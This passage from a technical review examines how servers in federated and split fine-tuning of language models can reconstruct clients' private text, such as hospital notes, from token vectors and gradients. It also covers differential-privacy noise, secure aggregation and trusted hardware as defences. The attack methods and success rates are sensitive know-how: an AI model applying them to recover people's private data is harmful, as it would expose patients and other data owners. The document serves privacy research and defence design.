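$$I(X; h_\ell) = H(X) - H(X \mid h_\ell)$$

where $H(X)$ is the uncertainty about the text beforehand and $H(X \mid h_\ell)$ is what remains after someone sees the vectors. If the layers are injective, as Nikolaou and colleagues proved for decoders under certain conditions, the vectors determine the text and nothing remains. The mutual information then equals $H(X)$ at every layer. For example, if a referral letter is equally likely to report a positive or a negative test and the adversary knows the rest, the vectors hold one bit about the result after layer 1 and still hold it after layer 32. Dropout, added noise or coarse rounding could destroy some of it, but depth alone does not.

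The privacy score therefore measures what one small network could extract. A score of 100 is suspect because it means the network got essentially no tokens right, whereas always guessing the most common token gets 2.64 per cent of WikiText-2 right. The network appears not to have learned even that rule. On GPT-2 Small, Ramesh and colleagues recovered nothing from the deepest cut, after layer 11 of 12, while the released SIPIT code recovered all 100 ten-token prompts from layer 12. However, SIPIT used the exact weights, which a server would not have after fine-tuning.

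Running an attack for more steps also improves recovery from deep layers, even though the vectors contain the same information. The slower attack in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* recovered 14 per cent of prompts exactly from GPT-2 Small's last layer with a limit of 250 steps per token, and 84 per cent with a limit of 2,000.

Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, studied why matching attacks struggle at depth. When they adjusted guessed embeddings directly, the gradients grew to about $10^{12}$ by layer 8, which made the search unstable. They developed Token Basis Selection (TBS), which builds each guessed embedding from a fixed set of basis vectors and adjusts only the weights on those vectors, within bounds. For a model of width 4,096, TBS adjusts about 4,000 numbers per token, whereas an earlier attack adjusted one for each vocabulary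 item. The table gives results for the 32-layer Llama-2-7B on 479 prompts of up to 63 tokens. F1 combines the precision and recall of the recovered tokens.

| Attack | Layer | Token F1 | Prompts recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct adjustment | 2 | 88.2 | 52.6% |
| Direct adjustment | 8 | 87.9 | 6.1% |
| TBS | 8 | 82.6 | 48.2% |
| TBS | 16 | 69.1 | 31.7% |
| TBS | 24 | 75.3 | 27.4% |
| TBS | 32 | 56.0 | 4.0% |

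Recovery falls with depth overall, but F1 is higher at layer 24 than at layer 16. Information about the text cannot increase between those layers, so the higher F1 must come from the search. Dong, Meng and colleagues suspect the same, because their attack stopped improving after 20,000 steps at layer 16 but continued to improve until 30,000 at layer 24. They also recovered a long medical prompt, of 4,112 tokens, from the middle layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with an F1 of 86.9, so length did not protect it.

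An analysis by Fan and colleagues helps explain how text can become harder to extract without any loss of information. A matching attack never reproduces the received vectors perfectly, and each layer can enlarge or shrink the remaining error as the attacker works backwards through it. If every layer enlarged the error by a factor of 1.5, it would grow about eightfold over five layers and more than 400,000-fold over 32, so the attacker would have to match the vectors far more precisely. Real layers vary a lot, and Fan and colleagues found that activation functions enlarge errors very little, although many people expect them to hinder inversion.

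Splitting the model at a deeper layer can still help a client against an attacker with limited computing power, particularly in combination with other measures. Politis and Pappas had the client compress each 768-entry GPT-2 vector to between 64 and 256 numbers, and gave an attacker who knew the compression method 128 steps to match the result. When the client used principal component analysis, a standard compression method, the attacker recovered 67 per cent of tokens at layer 2, 51 per cent at layer 6 and 19 per cent at layer 11. The TBS experiments used tens of thousands of steps, so the figure for layer 11 may understate the risk.

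A deep cut can also reduce accuracy. Ramesh and colleagues compared cuts in the first and last quarters of GPT-2 Small on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Moving the cut from the first quarter to the last lowered accuracy from 77.4 to 73.4 per cent when the server averaged the clients' LoRA matrices, and from 73.9 to 63.4 per cent when the clients trained only one of the two matrices. A clinic that runs 90 per cent of the layers also loses most of the memory savings that led it to choose split learning.

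### Why UnSplit failed on language models

The main evidence against text recovery comes from Yao and Li at the University of Toronto. In *Is Split Learning Privacy-Preserving for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models?*, they conclude that in most situations an honest-but-curious server cannot reconstruct the client's text. They tested UnSplit, an attack that works well on images. UnSplit alternates between adjusting a guessed input and a guessed copy of the client's layers until together they reproduce the received vectors, so it does not need the client's current weights.

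Yao and Li initialized the guessed copy with the public pretrained weights and used a U-shaped split with a single transformer layer at the client's input end. The table gives the percentage of tokens recovered from Wikipedia text.

| Model | First iteration | Second iteration, full fine-tuning | Second iteration, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 82.57% | 0.42% | 11.69% |
| OPT | 43.55% | 2.95% | 1.95% |
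| Llama 2 7B | 36.08% | 0.88% | 6.74% |
| Llama 3 8B | 19.82% | 0.12% | 0.20% |

UnSplit seems to be a weak attack on large models even when the server has the client's exact weights, as it does in the first iteration. In that iteration, UnSplit recovered only a fifth of the tokens from Llama 3 through one layer, whereas ActInv recovered about 99 per cent from Qwen3-8B through five layers. Dropout does not explain the gap, since switching it off in the first iteration made little difference to Yao and Li's results.

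The collapse in the second iteration is also hard to attribute to fine-tuning. Yao and Li used the AdamW optimiser with a learning rate of 0.000005 for full fine-tuning. If an iteration is a single training step, each weight moved by roughly that amount, and the server's pretrained copy was still almost exact. A server that kept its copy fixed would have faced nearly the same problem as in the first iteration. UnSplit instead adjusts millions of weights along with the text, so it can reduce the mismatch by changing the weights while the text remains wrong.

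Later attacks keep the copy fixed. Politis and Pappas compared an attacker who had only GPT-2's public layers with one who had the client's fine-tuned layers. Using the vectors alone, the first recovered 94.20 per cent of the tokens and the second 94.81 per cent, so knowing the fine-tuned weights helped little. However, the client had trained on only 128 short passages, and longer training could widen the difference.

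Yao and Li attribute the failure mainly to dropout and layer normalisation. Their evidence on dropout is strong, because UnSplit recovered over 80 per cent of the tokens from GPT-2 and over 50 per cent from OPT when they switched dropout off in the second iteration. Their account of layer normalisation is doubtful because it assumes that the layer stores averages from earlier training data. Standard layer normalisation calculates new averages from each token vector, so a server with the right weights gets the same result as the client.

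The effect of dropout is the least settled part of the dispute. Fan and colleagues tested their attack on inference, as did Dong, Meng and colleagues, and Politis and Pappas ran their main experiment on a frozen model. In a separate test by Politis and Pappas, the linear decoder recovered nearly as much text from training messages as from inference messages, with differences of less than 1.5 percentage points on code, Wikipedia text and dialogue. Dropout may hinder a decoder less than a matching attack, because a decoder does not have to reproduce the client's computation.

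Yao and Li excluded trained decoders from their study because they reasoned that an attacker would need text similar to the client's, and that privacy would already be lost if the attacker had it. Dai and colleagues' results contradict this, since their decoder was trained on Wikipedia articles and recovered social security numbers from personal records. The results also limit the value of Yao and Li's proposed defence, which is to train on public text in the first iteration and introduce private text afterwards. The defence covers the only iteration in which UnSplit worked, but Dai and colleagues recovered their victims' data from models that had already trained for five epochs.

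## Noise as a defence, and what it must cover

A client can try to defeat these attacks by adding random noise to what it sends. Enough noise will stop any attack, but it will also stop the model from learning. Differential privacy is the standard way to state how much protection a given amount of noise provides. The guarantee depends on whether the noise must hide one word, one text or everything a client holds.

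### What a privacy budget promises

Let $M$ be the random procedure that turns a client's data into what it releases, such as a gradient with noise added. Two datasets $D$ and $D'$ are adjacent if they differ in one record. The procedure satisfies $\varepsilon$-differential privacy if, for every adjacent pair and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[M(D') \in S]$$

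$\varepsilon$ is the privacy budget, and a smaller budget means stronger protection. Later computation on the output cannot weaken the guarantee. But budgets add up over rounds. If a hospital sends 50 noisy gradients computed from the same letter, each with a budget of 0.1, that letter has a total budget of up to 5.

The definition limits every membership attack. Let $p$ be the probability that the server guesses "member" when the letter is in the data, and $q$ the probability that it does so when another text has taken the letter's place. Then $p \le e^{\varepsilon} q$, and the same rule for the opposite guess gives $1-q \le e^{\varepsilon}(1-p)$. The server's advantage $p-q$ is largest when both hold with equality, so

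$$p - q \le \frac{e^{\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}$$

Nguyen, Vu and colleagues prove this bound for the membership game described earlier. When half the targets are members, the server can be right at most 73 per cent of the time at $\varepsilon = 1$, 99.3 per cent at $\varepsilon = 5$ and 99.995 per cent at $\varepsilon = 10$. Limiting every possible attack to 80 per cent accuracy requires a budget of no more than 1.39. A budget of 5 guarantees almost no protection, although the added noise may still defeat a particular attack.

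Gaussian noise, the usual choice for gradients, satisfies a slightly weaker version of the definition with a second parameter, $\delta$, which is roughly the probability that the bound fails.

### Where the noise goes and what counts as a record

A client or server can add noise in three places, which differ in whom they protect against.

| Place | Who never sees the exact values | Usual record |
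|---|---|---|
| The client's tokens or token vectors (local noise) | The server and everyone after it | A token or a text |
| Each client's update | The server and everyone after it | A text, or all of a client's data |
| The combined update | Other clients and users of the model, but not a server that adds the noise itself | A text, or all of a client's data |

Protection against the server reduces accuracy. If 30 clients each add noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to their own updates, the noise in the average has standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt{30}$. If a trusted server adds the same noise once to the sum, the noise in the average has standard deviation $\sigma/30$, which is about 5.5 times smaller.

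To limit what the update reveals about any one text, the client normally computes a separate gradient for each text and clips it, shrinking any gradient longer than a bound $C$. Adding or removing one text then changes the sum of the gradients by at most $C$, however many token vectors the text contributes. Clipping the whole update instead protects the client's entire dataset, but this needs much more noise if only a few hospitals take part.

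What the hospital can promise its patients depends on what counts as a record. If each token is a record, the guarantee limits what an adversary who knows the rest of a letter can learn about one missing word. If each text is a record, it limits what an adversary can learn about whether a letter was in the training data. A patient with 12 letters gets a weaker guarantee, with 12 times the text-level privacy budget, because the letters together may reveal more than any one of them does alone.

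### Why changing one word can change every vector

Token-level accounting is misleading when the client adds noise to token vectors. Suppose a client in split fine-tuning clips each of $n$ token vectors to length at most $C$ and sends them as a matrix $H$. To set the noise, the client needs the sensitivity, the largest distance between the matrices for two adjacent inputs.

For static embeddings, replacing one token changes one row. The row can move at most from $v$ to $-v$, where $v$ has length $C$, so the sensitivity is $2C$. After attention, replacing token $i$ in a decoder can change row $i$ and every later row:

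$$\lVert H - H' \rVert^2 = \sum_{j=i}^{n} \lVert h_j - h'_j \rVert^2 \le (n-i+1)(2C)^2$$

In an encoder, all $n$ rows can change whichever token the client replaces. A guarantee must cover the worst position, so the sensitivity bound is $2C\sqrt{n}$ in both cases. This is 5.7 times the static value for 32 tokens and 28 times for an 800-token note. Gaussian noise must grow by the same factor to keep its guarantee. If the client instead adds Laplace-type noise to each row separately, with a budget of $\varepsilon$ per row, the budget for one word can reach $n\varepsilon$, or $32\varepsilon$ for a 32-token text.

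In the toy model, changing "Ann owes Bob" to "Ann paid Bob" moves the middle word's vector by 1.33 after one bidirectional layer, and the vectors for "Ann" and "Bob" by 0.33 each. The whole matrix therefore moves by $\sqrt{1.33^2 + 0.33^2 + 0.33^2}$, or 1.41. Noise that covers only the middle vector's movement is slightly too small here.

The factor of 5.7 applies to the worst case, in which two vectors point in opposite directions, and real vectors rarely do. At the lowest cosine similarity that Deng and colleagues found in BERT, vectors of equal length differ by 42 per cent of that length, while the bound allows 200 per cent. But a client cannot base a guarantee on distances measured in a sample, because vectors from another text may be further apart. The client could instead subtract a public average vector before clipping, which would let it use a smaller $C$ without losing much information.

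Another solution is to add the noise before the first attention layer. One word then changes only one input, so the sensitivity is $2C$, and the guarantee carries over to everything the model computes afterwards. The noise still hides only one word, and the rest of the text may reveal it. If the hospital counts a whole text as the record, every row may change, so the sensitivity is $2C\sqrt{n}$. In the worst case, hiding one word in contextual vectors therefore takes as much noise as hiding the entire text.

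### A server's detector against local noise

Vu and colleagues repeated their membership games with four mechanisms that randomise the client's data locally. The simplest, generalised randomised response, keeps the true value with probability $e^{\varepsilon}/(e^{\varepsilon}+k-1)$, where $k$ is the number of possible values, and otherwise picks one of the others at random. RAPPOR, histogram encoding and dBitFlipPM encode the value as a list of bits or numbers, then perturb the list.

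The table gives the AUC of the attack that uses fully connected layers and one token's vector. Each range covers the five language models.

| Mechanism | $\varepsilon = 10$ | $\varepsilon = 7.5$ | $\varepsilon = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalised randomised response | 1.00 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.73–0.79 |
| RAPPOR | 0.95–0.98 | 0.64–0.82 | 0.51–0.58 |
| Histogram encoding | 0.78–0.86 | 0.61–0.66 | 0.50–0.56 |
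| dBitFlipPM | 0.96–0.99 | 0.65–0.80 | 0.54–0.63 |
| Average of the four | 0.92–0.96 | 0.73–0.82 | 0.59–0.63 |

Randomised response leaks about as much at $\varepsilon = 5$ as the average mechanism does at 7.5, so Vu and colleagues are wrong to conclude from the averages that almost all attacks fail at $\varepsilon = 5$. The attack that uses the whole text's vectors reached an AUC of 0.85 to 0.96 against randomised response at that setting. A hospital that chose its defence by $\varepsilon$ alone could therefore end up with a weak one.

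Without noise, the whole-text and one-token attacks both scored 100 per cent. At $\varepsilon = 7.5$, the whole-text attack averaged 0.87 to 0.90, clearly above the one-token attack. It compares 32 times as many entries, so random errors affect it less. The self-attention attack did worse than both, falling to between 0.51 and 0.56 at $\varepsilon = 5$.

Attacking a deeper layer did not reliably reduce the leak. At $\varepsilon = 10$, the one-token attack on RoBERTa had an AUC of 0.92 at the first layer and 0.94 at both the middle and last layers. Its accuracy was highest at the middle layer, where Vu and colleagues suggest the tokens are further apart. In GPT-1, the AUC fell steadily with depth, from 0.97 to 0.90. Each figure comes from only 160 games, which is too few to rank layers that differ by two or three points but enough to show that depth is not a dependable defence.

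Vu and colleagues do not make clear what counts as a record in their experiments. They write that they applied the mechanisms "at the token's index level", and also that the budget is "applied once to the whole dataset". If "index" meant a token's number in the vocabulary, randomised response at $\varepsilon = 10$ would keep the right token only 30 per cent of the time in GPT-2, which has 50,257 tokens, and the attack could not have reached an AUC of 1.00. The mechanism must have chosen among far fewer values, perhaps those of a single vector entry. If each of the vector's 768 entries had its own budget, the budget for the whole vector could be 768 times the stated figure. They also give no task accuracy at these noise levels, so their results do not show how much accuracy a hospital would lose by using this protection.

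### A theory for locally protected images

Nguyen, Vu and colleagues extended the theory behind both attacks to clients that add local noise, with vision models as their subject. For the attack on fully connected layers, let $P$ be the probability that the noise moves a record out of its own neighbourhood, a ball whose radius is half the smallest distance between two possible values. With $n$ records and $m$ possible outputs, the server's advantage is at least

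$$1 - \frac{n+m-1}{m-1}\,P$$

The detector can miss the target if the noise moves it out of its neighbourhood, which happens with probability $P$. It can raise a false alarm if the noise moves another record in, which happens with probability at most $nP/(m-1)$. With $n = 40$ records, $m = 1{,}024$ possible outputs and $P = 0.1$, the advantage is at least about 0.90. With two possible outputs, the two probabilities can total $41P$, so the bound is uninformative unless $P$ is below 0.024.

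In experiments on the image collections CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the fully connected attack succeeded nearly every time as $\varepsilon$ approached 6. Using the BitRand mechanism to push the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 below 80 per cent required giving up at least 20 per cent in accuracy.

The self-attention attack on vision transformers approached 100 per cent at $\varepsilon = 3$, where the models already performed much worse. A budget of 3 for a whole image would limit any attack to 95.3 per cent. But Nguyen, Vu and colleagues add noise to the vector of each patch separately, so the budget for an image, which has many patches, may be far larger. The same problem arises when noise is added to separate tokens.

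They caution that their analysis may not apply directly to text, because it treats the noise as continuous while tokens are discrete. The upper limit on the server's advantage still applies, because it follows from the definition of differential privacy alone. They also ran the attacks on four text datasets and found that the risk persisted, depending on the privacy budget.

### Noise and pruning on the update

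Deng and colleagues tested ProjRes, which looks for a candidate's vector in the span of the gradient, against two defences that change the gradient. In the first, the client clips the gradient to a length of 1.0 and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. In the second, pruning, the client sets all but the largest entries to zero before sending the gradient. The table gives the attack's AUC for BERT-Base with adapters on CoLA at three batch sizes. Without a defence, task accuracy was 91.2 per cent.

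| Defence | Batch of 1 | Batch of 4 | Batch of 16 | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, $\sigma = 0.01$ | 0.551 | 0.996 | 0.863 | 84.1% |
| Noise, $\sigma = 0.1$ | 0.582 | 0.534 | 0.524 | 51.0% |
| Noise, $\sigma = 1$ | 0.490 | 0.501 | 0.507 | 50.9% |
| Pruning 70% of entries | 1.000 | 0.817 | 0.694 | 90.7% |
| Pruning 90% | 0.954 | 0.714 | 0.550 | 89.3% |
| Pruning 99.9% | 0.609 | 0.664 | 0.513 | 81.4% |

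At $\sigma = 0.1$, the AUC was between 0.52 and 0.58 at every batch size, so the attack did little better than guessing. But the model also did no better than chance on a binary task. The results in this table contradict the claim in the abstract that ProjRes remains effective under strong differential privacy.

Deng and colleagues report no $\varepsilon$. If they clipped each text's gradient separately and added the noise to the sum, then at $\delta = 10^{-5}$ the per-round $\varepsilon$ is about 4.4 for $\sigma = 1$, about 92 for $\sigma = 0.1$ and more than 5,000 for $\sigma = 0.01$. By this measure, ProjRes still worked in the table only under noise that gave practically no formal privacy guarantee.

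The attack worked better early in training. After one epoch, $\sigma = 0.1$ still left an AUC of 1.00 for a batch of one text and 0.91 for a batch of two, but only 0.54 for a batch of 16. With $\sigma = 1$, the AUC stayed close to 0.5 at every batch size. Gradients usually shrink as a model learns its training texts, so the same noise probably hides them better later. A hospital that chose its noise level from tests on a nearly trained model could leave its first rounds exposed.

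The size of the trainable module helps to explain the loss of accuracy. These adapters have about 7.1 million weights, so noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on each weight has a total length of about 266. If the clipping bound applies to the whole gradient, the gradient's length is at most 1. Averaging over 30 clients reduces the noise's length to about 49, still far longer than the gradient. This length grows with the square root of the number of weights, so a smaller module receives less noise in total at the same clipping bound and $\sigma$.

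Pruning looks better than Deng and colleagues suggest when they conclude that both defences struggle to balance privacy and performance. With 16 texts per batch, pruning 90 per cent of the entries cut the AUC to 0.55 and lowered accuracy by only 1.8 points. Pruning works against ProjRes because a row with missing entries is no longer an exact weighted sum of token vectors. With one text per batch, though, the same pruning left the AUC at 0.95, and pruning offers no formal guarantee at any batch size.

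ProjRes also treats the pruned or noisy gradient as exact. A server that knew about the pruning could compare only the entries that remain, and one that knew about the noise could keep only the strongest directions in the gradient. Deng and colleagues leave such adapted attacks to future work, so an AUC near 0.5 applies only to this version of ProjRes, and a better attack might still succeed.

### Noise on token vectors in split fine-tuning

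In split fine-tuning, the client sends token vectors to the server's layers, so it has to hide the text while preserving the information the model uses. In *PrivTune* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2025), the client runs the first few layers of the model, adds noise to each token's vector and sends the result to a server that trains a LoRA module. The client adds the noise in chosen directions rather than equally in all directions.

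PrivTune builds on $d_\chi$-privacy, a relaxed form of differential privacy in which the budget grows with the distance between two inputs:

$$\ln \frac{\Pr[M(x)=y]}{\Pr[M(x')=y]} \le \varepsilon\, d(x,x')$$

Distant inputs may be easy to distinguish, even though similar ones are hard to tell apart. At $\varepsilon = 10$, two inputs at distance 5 have an effective budget of 50, so this $\varepsilon$ is not comparable with an ordinary $\varepsilon$ of 10.

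For each token, the client first computes a perturbation $p^*$ that makes the vector less like those of its nearest neighbours and more like those of tokens a few steps further away. It limits the size of $p^*$ to preserve the meaning. It then draws the actual noise $p$ at random around $p^*$, with density proportional to

$$\exp\left(-\frac{\varepsilon}{S\,\Delta}\,\lVert p - p^* \rVert\right)$$

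Here $\Delta$ is the sensitivity and $S$, between 0 and 1, depends on how important the token is to the task. Liu and colleagues intend important tokens to receive less noise, but under their formulas these tokens receive more, because $S$ rises with importance and a larger $S$ means more noise.

The varying scale also undermines the formal guarantee. If two tokens have different values of $S$, their noise densities fall off at different rates. Far from the centre, the ratio between the two densities grows without limit, so no fixed $\varepsilon$ can bound it for every output. PrivTune also sets the noise token by token, although attention has already mixed the vectors. Support for the method therefore has to come from its experiments.

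The table shows results for Llama-3 on SST, with three layers on the client's side. Attack success means success in recovering the input from what the client sends.

| Privacy parameter | Attack success | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 82.6% | 96.3% |
| 80 | 51.4% | 95.7% |
| 40 | 41.2% | 93.5% |
| 20 | 21.0% | 90.2% |
| 10 | 8.3% | 89.8% |

The strongest setting lowers accuracy by 6.5 points. The smaller loss given in the abstract, 3.33 per cent at an attack success of 10 per cent, is for RoBERTa. In a separate test with RoBERTa on blog posts, ordinary $d_\chi$ noise alone cut attack success from 79.8 to 11.8 per cent, and the full method cut it to 8.8 per cent. The main benefit of the aimed noise and the importance scores was higher accuracy, which was 92.4 per cent with them and 88.1 per cent without.

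The attacker in these tests knows the client's layers but not the defence, which Liu and colleagues assume the client keeps secret. An attacker who knew the method could run it on public text and train a decoder on the noisy vectors. The attacks tested were also fairly weak. On unprotected vectors, they succeeded less often after three layers than the matching attack ActInv did after five. Fan and colleagues found that ActInv still worked against both random noise and sparsification, which zeroes some of the entries. The attacks' low success rates against PrivTune may therefore not hold for a stronger attack.

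Politis and Pappas tested a random projection for *LLM-Attack Suite*. An attacker unaware of the projection recovered tokens at a lower rate than always guessing the most common token would, but the projection also largely prevented the model from learning.

*Privacy-Preserving Split Learning for Federated LLM Fine-Tuning* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more basic problem with adding noise to the vectors when the model learns to predict the next token. In a U-shaped split, the server has a copy of the client's last layers, so it can predict the next token just as the client does. Noise therefore can't ruin the server's predictions without also ruining the client's, and training improves both.

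The server gets only the model's prediction of each token, so this leak is as accurate as the model. The argument is weaker for a classifier, because its labels are not the text. PrivTune reports good results on text generation, with a ROUGE-L score of 60 on a question-answering dataset at an attack success rate of 10 per cent, but none of its attacks recovers the text from the model's predictions.

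Jin and colleagues' solution, PrivPair, gives the client two small adapters. One perturbs the outgoing vectors, and the other converts the server's reply into vectors that the client's last layers can use. The client can train the pair on public text. The server may know every weight of the model after every local step, but not the adapters. PrivPair relies on this secrecy instead of a formal guarantee, and a server that already knew some of the client's texts might be able to work out what the first adapter does.

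Noise can stop a narrow leak with little increase in model error. In *Separating Measurement Failures from Defence Failures in Split Language-Model Privacy*, Politis and Pappas (2026) examined a client that hid its real token vectors among decoys. The decoys had no effect on the error, so their gradients were exactly zero, and the server could separate real from decoy vectors in all 4,096 batches inspected per run. Clipping each gradient row and adding Gaussian noise reduced the server's accuracy at this task to chance, while the model's error on held-out text rose by only about 0.01 nats. Politis and Pappas did not test whether anyone could still reconstruct the text from the noisy gradients.

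In a pilot study of seven other defences based on noise or coarse rounding, all seven leaked information. Trained probes could estimate from the protected data how much of a passage was punctuation. Their correlations were 0.79 to 0.89 higher than those of the controls, and the study's limit for this difference was 0.02.

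## Choices in designing a federated fine-tuning pipeline

A pipeline designer can do little about the argument's first premise, because attention creates the sentence signature and only noise or coarse rounding can blur it. Most design choices limit what the pipeline exposes (the second premise) or make it harder for an adversary to check or invert what it sees (the third). Suppose ten hospitals tune a model of width 4,096, such as Llama-3.1-8B, and each trains on 16 notes of 200 tokens per round.

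### Updates or activations

Sending updates instead of token vectors reduces exposure more than any other choice that leaves the server's software and hardware unchanged. An update mixes the vectors together, whereas a server in a split pipeline receives each one separately and can invert it. To send updates, the hospital has to run the whole model, which takes about 14 GB of memory in Fed-MedLoRA.

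Sending updates also usually takes less traffic than sending token vectors. At 16 bits per number, the vectors for a batch of 3,200 tokens take up 26 MB. Liu and colleagues count four crossings per batch in a U-shaped split, which brings the total to 105 MB. Fed-MedLoRA's LoRA update would take 84 MB in each direction at the same precision, however many notes the hospital uses. For 1,000 notes of 800 tokens each, the split pipeline would send about 26 GB per pass.

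A clinic without enough memory could try to protect the vectors with a less demanding defence, such as secret mixup, which blends each activation with a private decoy from an earlier batch. When Politis and Pappas tested it on GPT-2, their attacks recovered at most 1.48 per cent of 32-token passages exactly, but still recovered 83 to 91 per cent of the tokens and 48 to 66 per cent of the names. Errors elsewhere in a passage do little to protect a patient whose name is recovered. The defence also raised the model's perplexity by 27 to 32 per cent.

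### The trainable module

The choice of which modules to train determines which vectors enter the gradient and how well an adversary can separate them. The embedding table and the output matrix are best left frozen, because the embedding table's gradient can reveal a client's words and the output matrix's gradient contains the vectors of the prefixes before each word. A classification head is also risky because it usually receives a single full-width vector per note. The hospitals can avoid training one by having the model write its answer as text.

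Training LoRA only on the first layer's query or value projection would keep contextual vectors out of the module's input, but the error signals in its gradient would still depend on the rest of the text. This restriction would also limit how much the model can adapt.

A small rank protects better against the known attacks. At rank 16, the hospital's 3,200 tokens are 200 times as many as the exact span test can handle. The hospitals could add protection by fixing the matrix $A$ and training only $B$, whose gradient contains only compressed token vectors, but this would make the module less flexible.

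A server can compare whole updates even when the module is small. If a hospital trains on one note, without dropout or noise, the server can compute the gradient that a candidate note would produce and check whether it matches the hospital's update. This works at any rank, so a hospital should never send an update based on a single note.

### Tokens per update

One hospital's 3,200 tokens are fewer than the model's width of 4,096, so the span test can work if the hospital trains a full query matrix and the server can read its update. Using 21 notes before each update would raise the count to 4,200 tokens, too many for the exact test, but the hospital would then average its updates with the other hospitals less often.

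Two updates computed from the same number of tokens can reveal very different amounts of text. Kalikman and colleagues attacked gradients from Gemma-3-4B-IT that were computed from 128 tokens, with a little noise added. Their attack scored 91 on word overlap when the tokens formed one passage, but 40 when they formed eight passages of 16. A hospital with a few long notes may therefore be more exposed than one with many short notes, even if both have the same total number of tokens.

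### Secure aggregation

The hospitals can raise the count much further by letting the server see only the sum of their updates. In the classic form of secure aggregation, each hospital hides its update behind random masks that cancel in the sum:

1. Every pair of hospitals agrees on a secret random seed, using a key exchange that the server cannot read.
2. Both hospitals expand the seed into the same mask, a list of random numbers as long as the update.
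3. One of them adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it.
4. The server adds up all the masked updates, and the masks cancel.

If $u_k$ is hospital $k$'s update in whole numbers and $m_{jk}$ is the mask that hospitals $j$ and $k$ share, hospital $k$ sends

$$y_k = u_k + \sum_{j>k} m_{kj} - \sum_{j<k} m_{jk} \pmod R$$

The arithmetic wraps around at $R$, like the hours on a clock, so a masked number looks uniformly random. For example, suppose $R$ is 100 and three hospitals have the updates 5, 2 and 4. The masks are 37 for the first and second hospitals, 81 for the first and third, and 64 for the second and third. The hospitals send 23, 29 and 59. These add up to 111, which wraps around to 11, the true sum.

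If a hospital loses its connection halfway, its masks no longer cancel. To prepare for this, the hospitals split the secrets used to generate the masks into shares, so that a large enough group of them can help the server remove the masks that didn't cancel. Each hospital also adds a private mask, which protects an update that arrives after the server has removed the pairwise masks.

This takes several rounds of messages, and devices have to stay online throughout. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) describes a newer Google protocol that needs only one message from each device. Summing the encrypted messages also sums their keys, and small committees of devices hold hints that can decrypt only the total, which already includes noise. Google built the protocol for usage statistics, not for fine-tuning language models.

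Secure aggregation reveals the sum of the participants' updates to the server, which needs it to update the model. If only two hospitals take part, each can subtract its own update from the sum to recover the other's. A malicious server could also invent nine of the ten participants and subtract their updates to expose the real participant's update, so the hospitals need a way to verify each other's identity. They also can no longer inspect individual updates, which makes a faulty or sabotaged one harder to find.

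### What a sum of 32,000 tokens hides

Together, the ten hospitals contribute 32,000 tokens, about 7.8 times the model's width. In a layer where all these tokens add independent vectors, the gradient spans the whole space, so every candidate passes the span test. A curious hospital that subtracts its own update is still left with 28,800 tokens, or 7.0 times the width. Nine hospitals would have to pool their updates to get below the width, because if only eight did, the other two would still contribute 6,400 tokens.

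However, this protection depends on how many independent vectors reach a layer, which can be far fewer than the number of tokens. For example, if a classifier reads only the last token's vector, the gradient of the query matrix in its last layer contains one vector per note, or 160 in total. If the hospitals train that matrix at full width, the span test can work on the sum of all ten updates.

The first layer has a similar weakness. In a Llama model, every occurrence of a token enters this layer's query matrix as the same vector. If the 160 notes use fewer than 4,096 different tokens, which is plausible for notes from similar wards, the sum may still reveal which tokens they contain.

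Other attacks can recover text even when the number of tokens exceeds the model's width. Shrikanth and colleagues recovered between 42 and 76 texts exactly, depending on the dataset, from averages over 512 texts of up to 16 tokens each. Together, those texts had up to 10.7 times as many tokens as the width of Pythia-160M. This attack does not threaten hospitals that freeze the embedding table and the output matrix.

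Counting bits also suggests that a token count above the width guarantees nothing about future attacks, although it is a reason to expect known span attacks to fail. A token from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes 17 bits, so 32,000 tokens take at most 544,000 bits. The gradient of one full query matrix, at 16 bits per entry, takes about 268 million bits. This does not prove that the gradient contains the whole text, but the gradient is more than large enough to hold it. The span test fails because it uses only the directions in the gradient and ignores everything else.

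The sum also offers little protection against a malicious server. The detector by Vu and colleagues responds to a single matching token in a batch of any size.

### Trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected part of a processor and its memory that even the machine's operator should not be able to read. Through remote attestation, the hardware signs a fingerprint of the software it is running, and outsiders can compare that fingerprint with the one they expect. Training inside a TEE keeps the gradients and token vectors there, which removes the exposure assumed in the second premise.

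Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, describe a system of this kind that Google uses to train models for its Android keyboard, Gboard. It builds on an architecture that Eichner, Ramage and colleagues (2024) presented in *Confidential Federated Computations*. Unlike ordinary federated learning, it has devices upload their training data in encrypted form:

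1. The device obtains a public key from a key service that itself runs in TEEs. It checks that a public log lists the key service's software and an access policy.
2. The device encrypts its data and ties it to that policy, which contains the exact training program and the fingerprints of the software that may run it.
3. The key service releases the decryption key only to TEEs that match the policy.
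4. A main TEE runs the program and shares the work with other TEEs after checking their fingerprints.
5. The program adds noise for differential privacy and releases the trained model.

Without owning a participating device, outsiders can read the training program, rebuild the other software from its public source code and check that the fingerprints match. Attestation proves which program ran, but someone still has to establish that the program protects the data. The operator may supply settings and some private data-processing steps at run time, so auditors have to confirm that the privacy guarantee holds whatever these contain.

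The system also has to stop the operator from repeating a round. Each repetition would draw fresh noise, and the operator could remove much of it by averaging the results. After a crash, the program can therefore resume only from a point at or after its last published result.

Daly and colleagues state their privacy budgets in zCDP, a version of differential privacy suited to Gaussian noise. A lower budget means more protection. In a live test with 3.5 million devices in each group, the best new English model had a budget of 0.215, against 0.641 for the model then in use. Typing speed and the share of words that users corrected did not change noticeably. Training took three weeks instead of two months.

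These budgets limit what anyone can infer about one device from the released models. For a budget $\rho$, a standard inequality limits the advantage in a membership game to

$$\mathrm{Adv} \le \sqrt{\rho/2}$$

At 0.215 the limit is 0.33, so an adversary guessing whether a device took part can be right at most 66 per cent of the time. At 0.641 the adversary can be right at most 78 per cent of the time.

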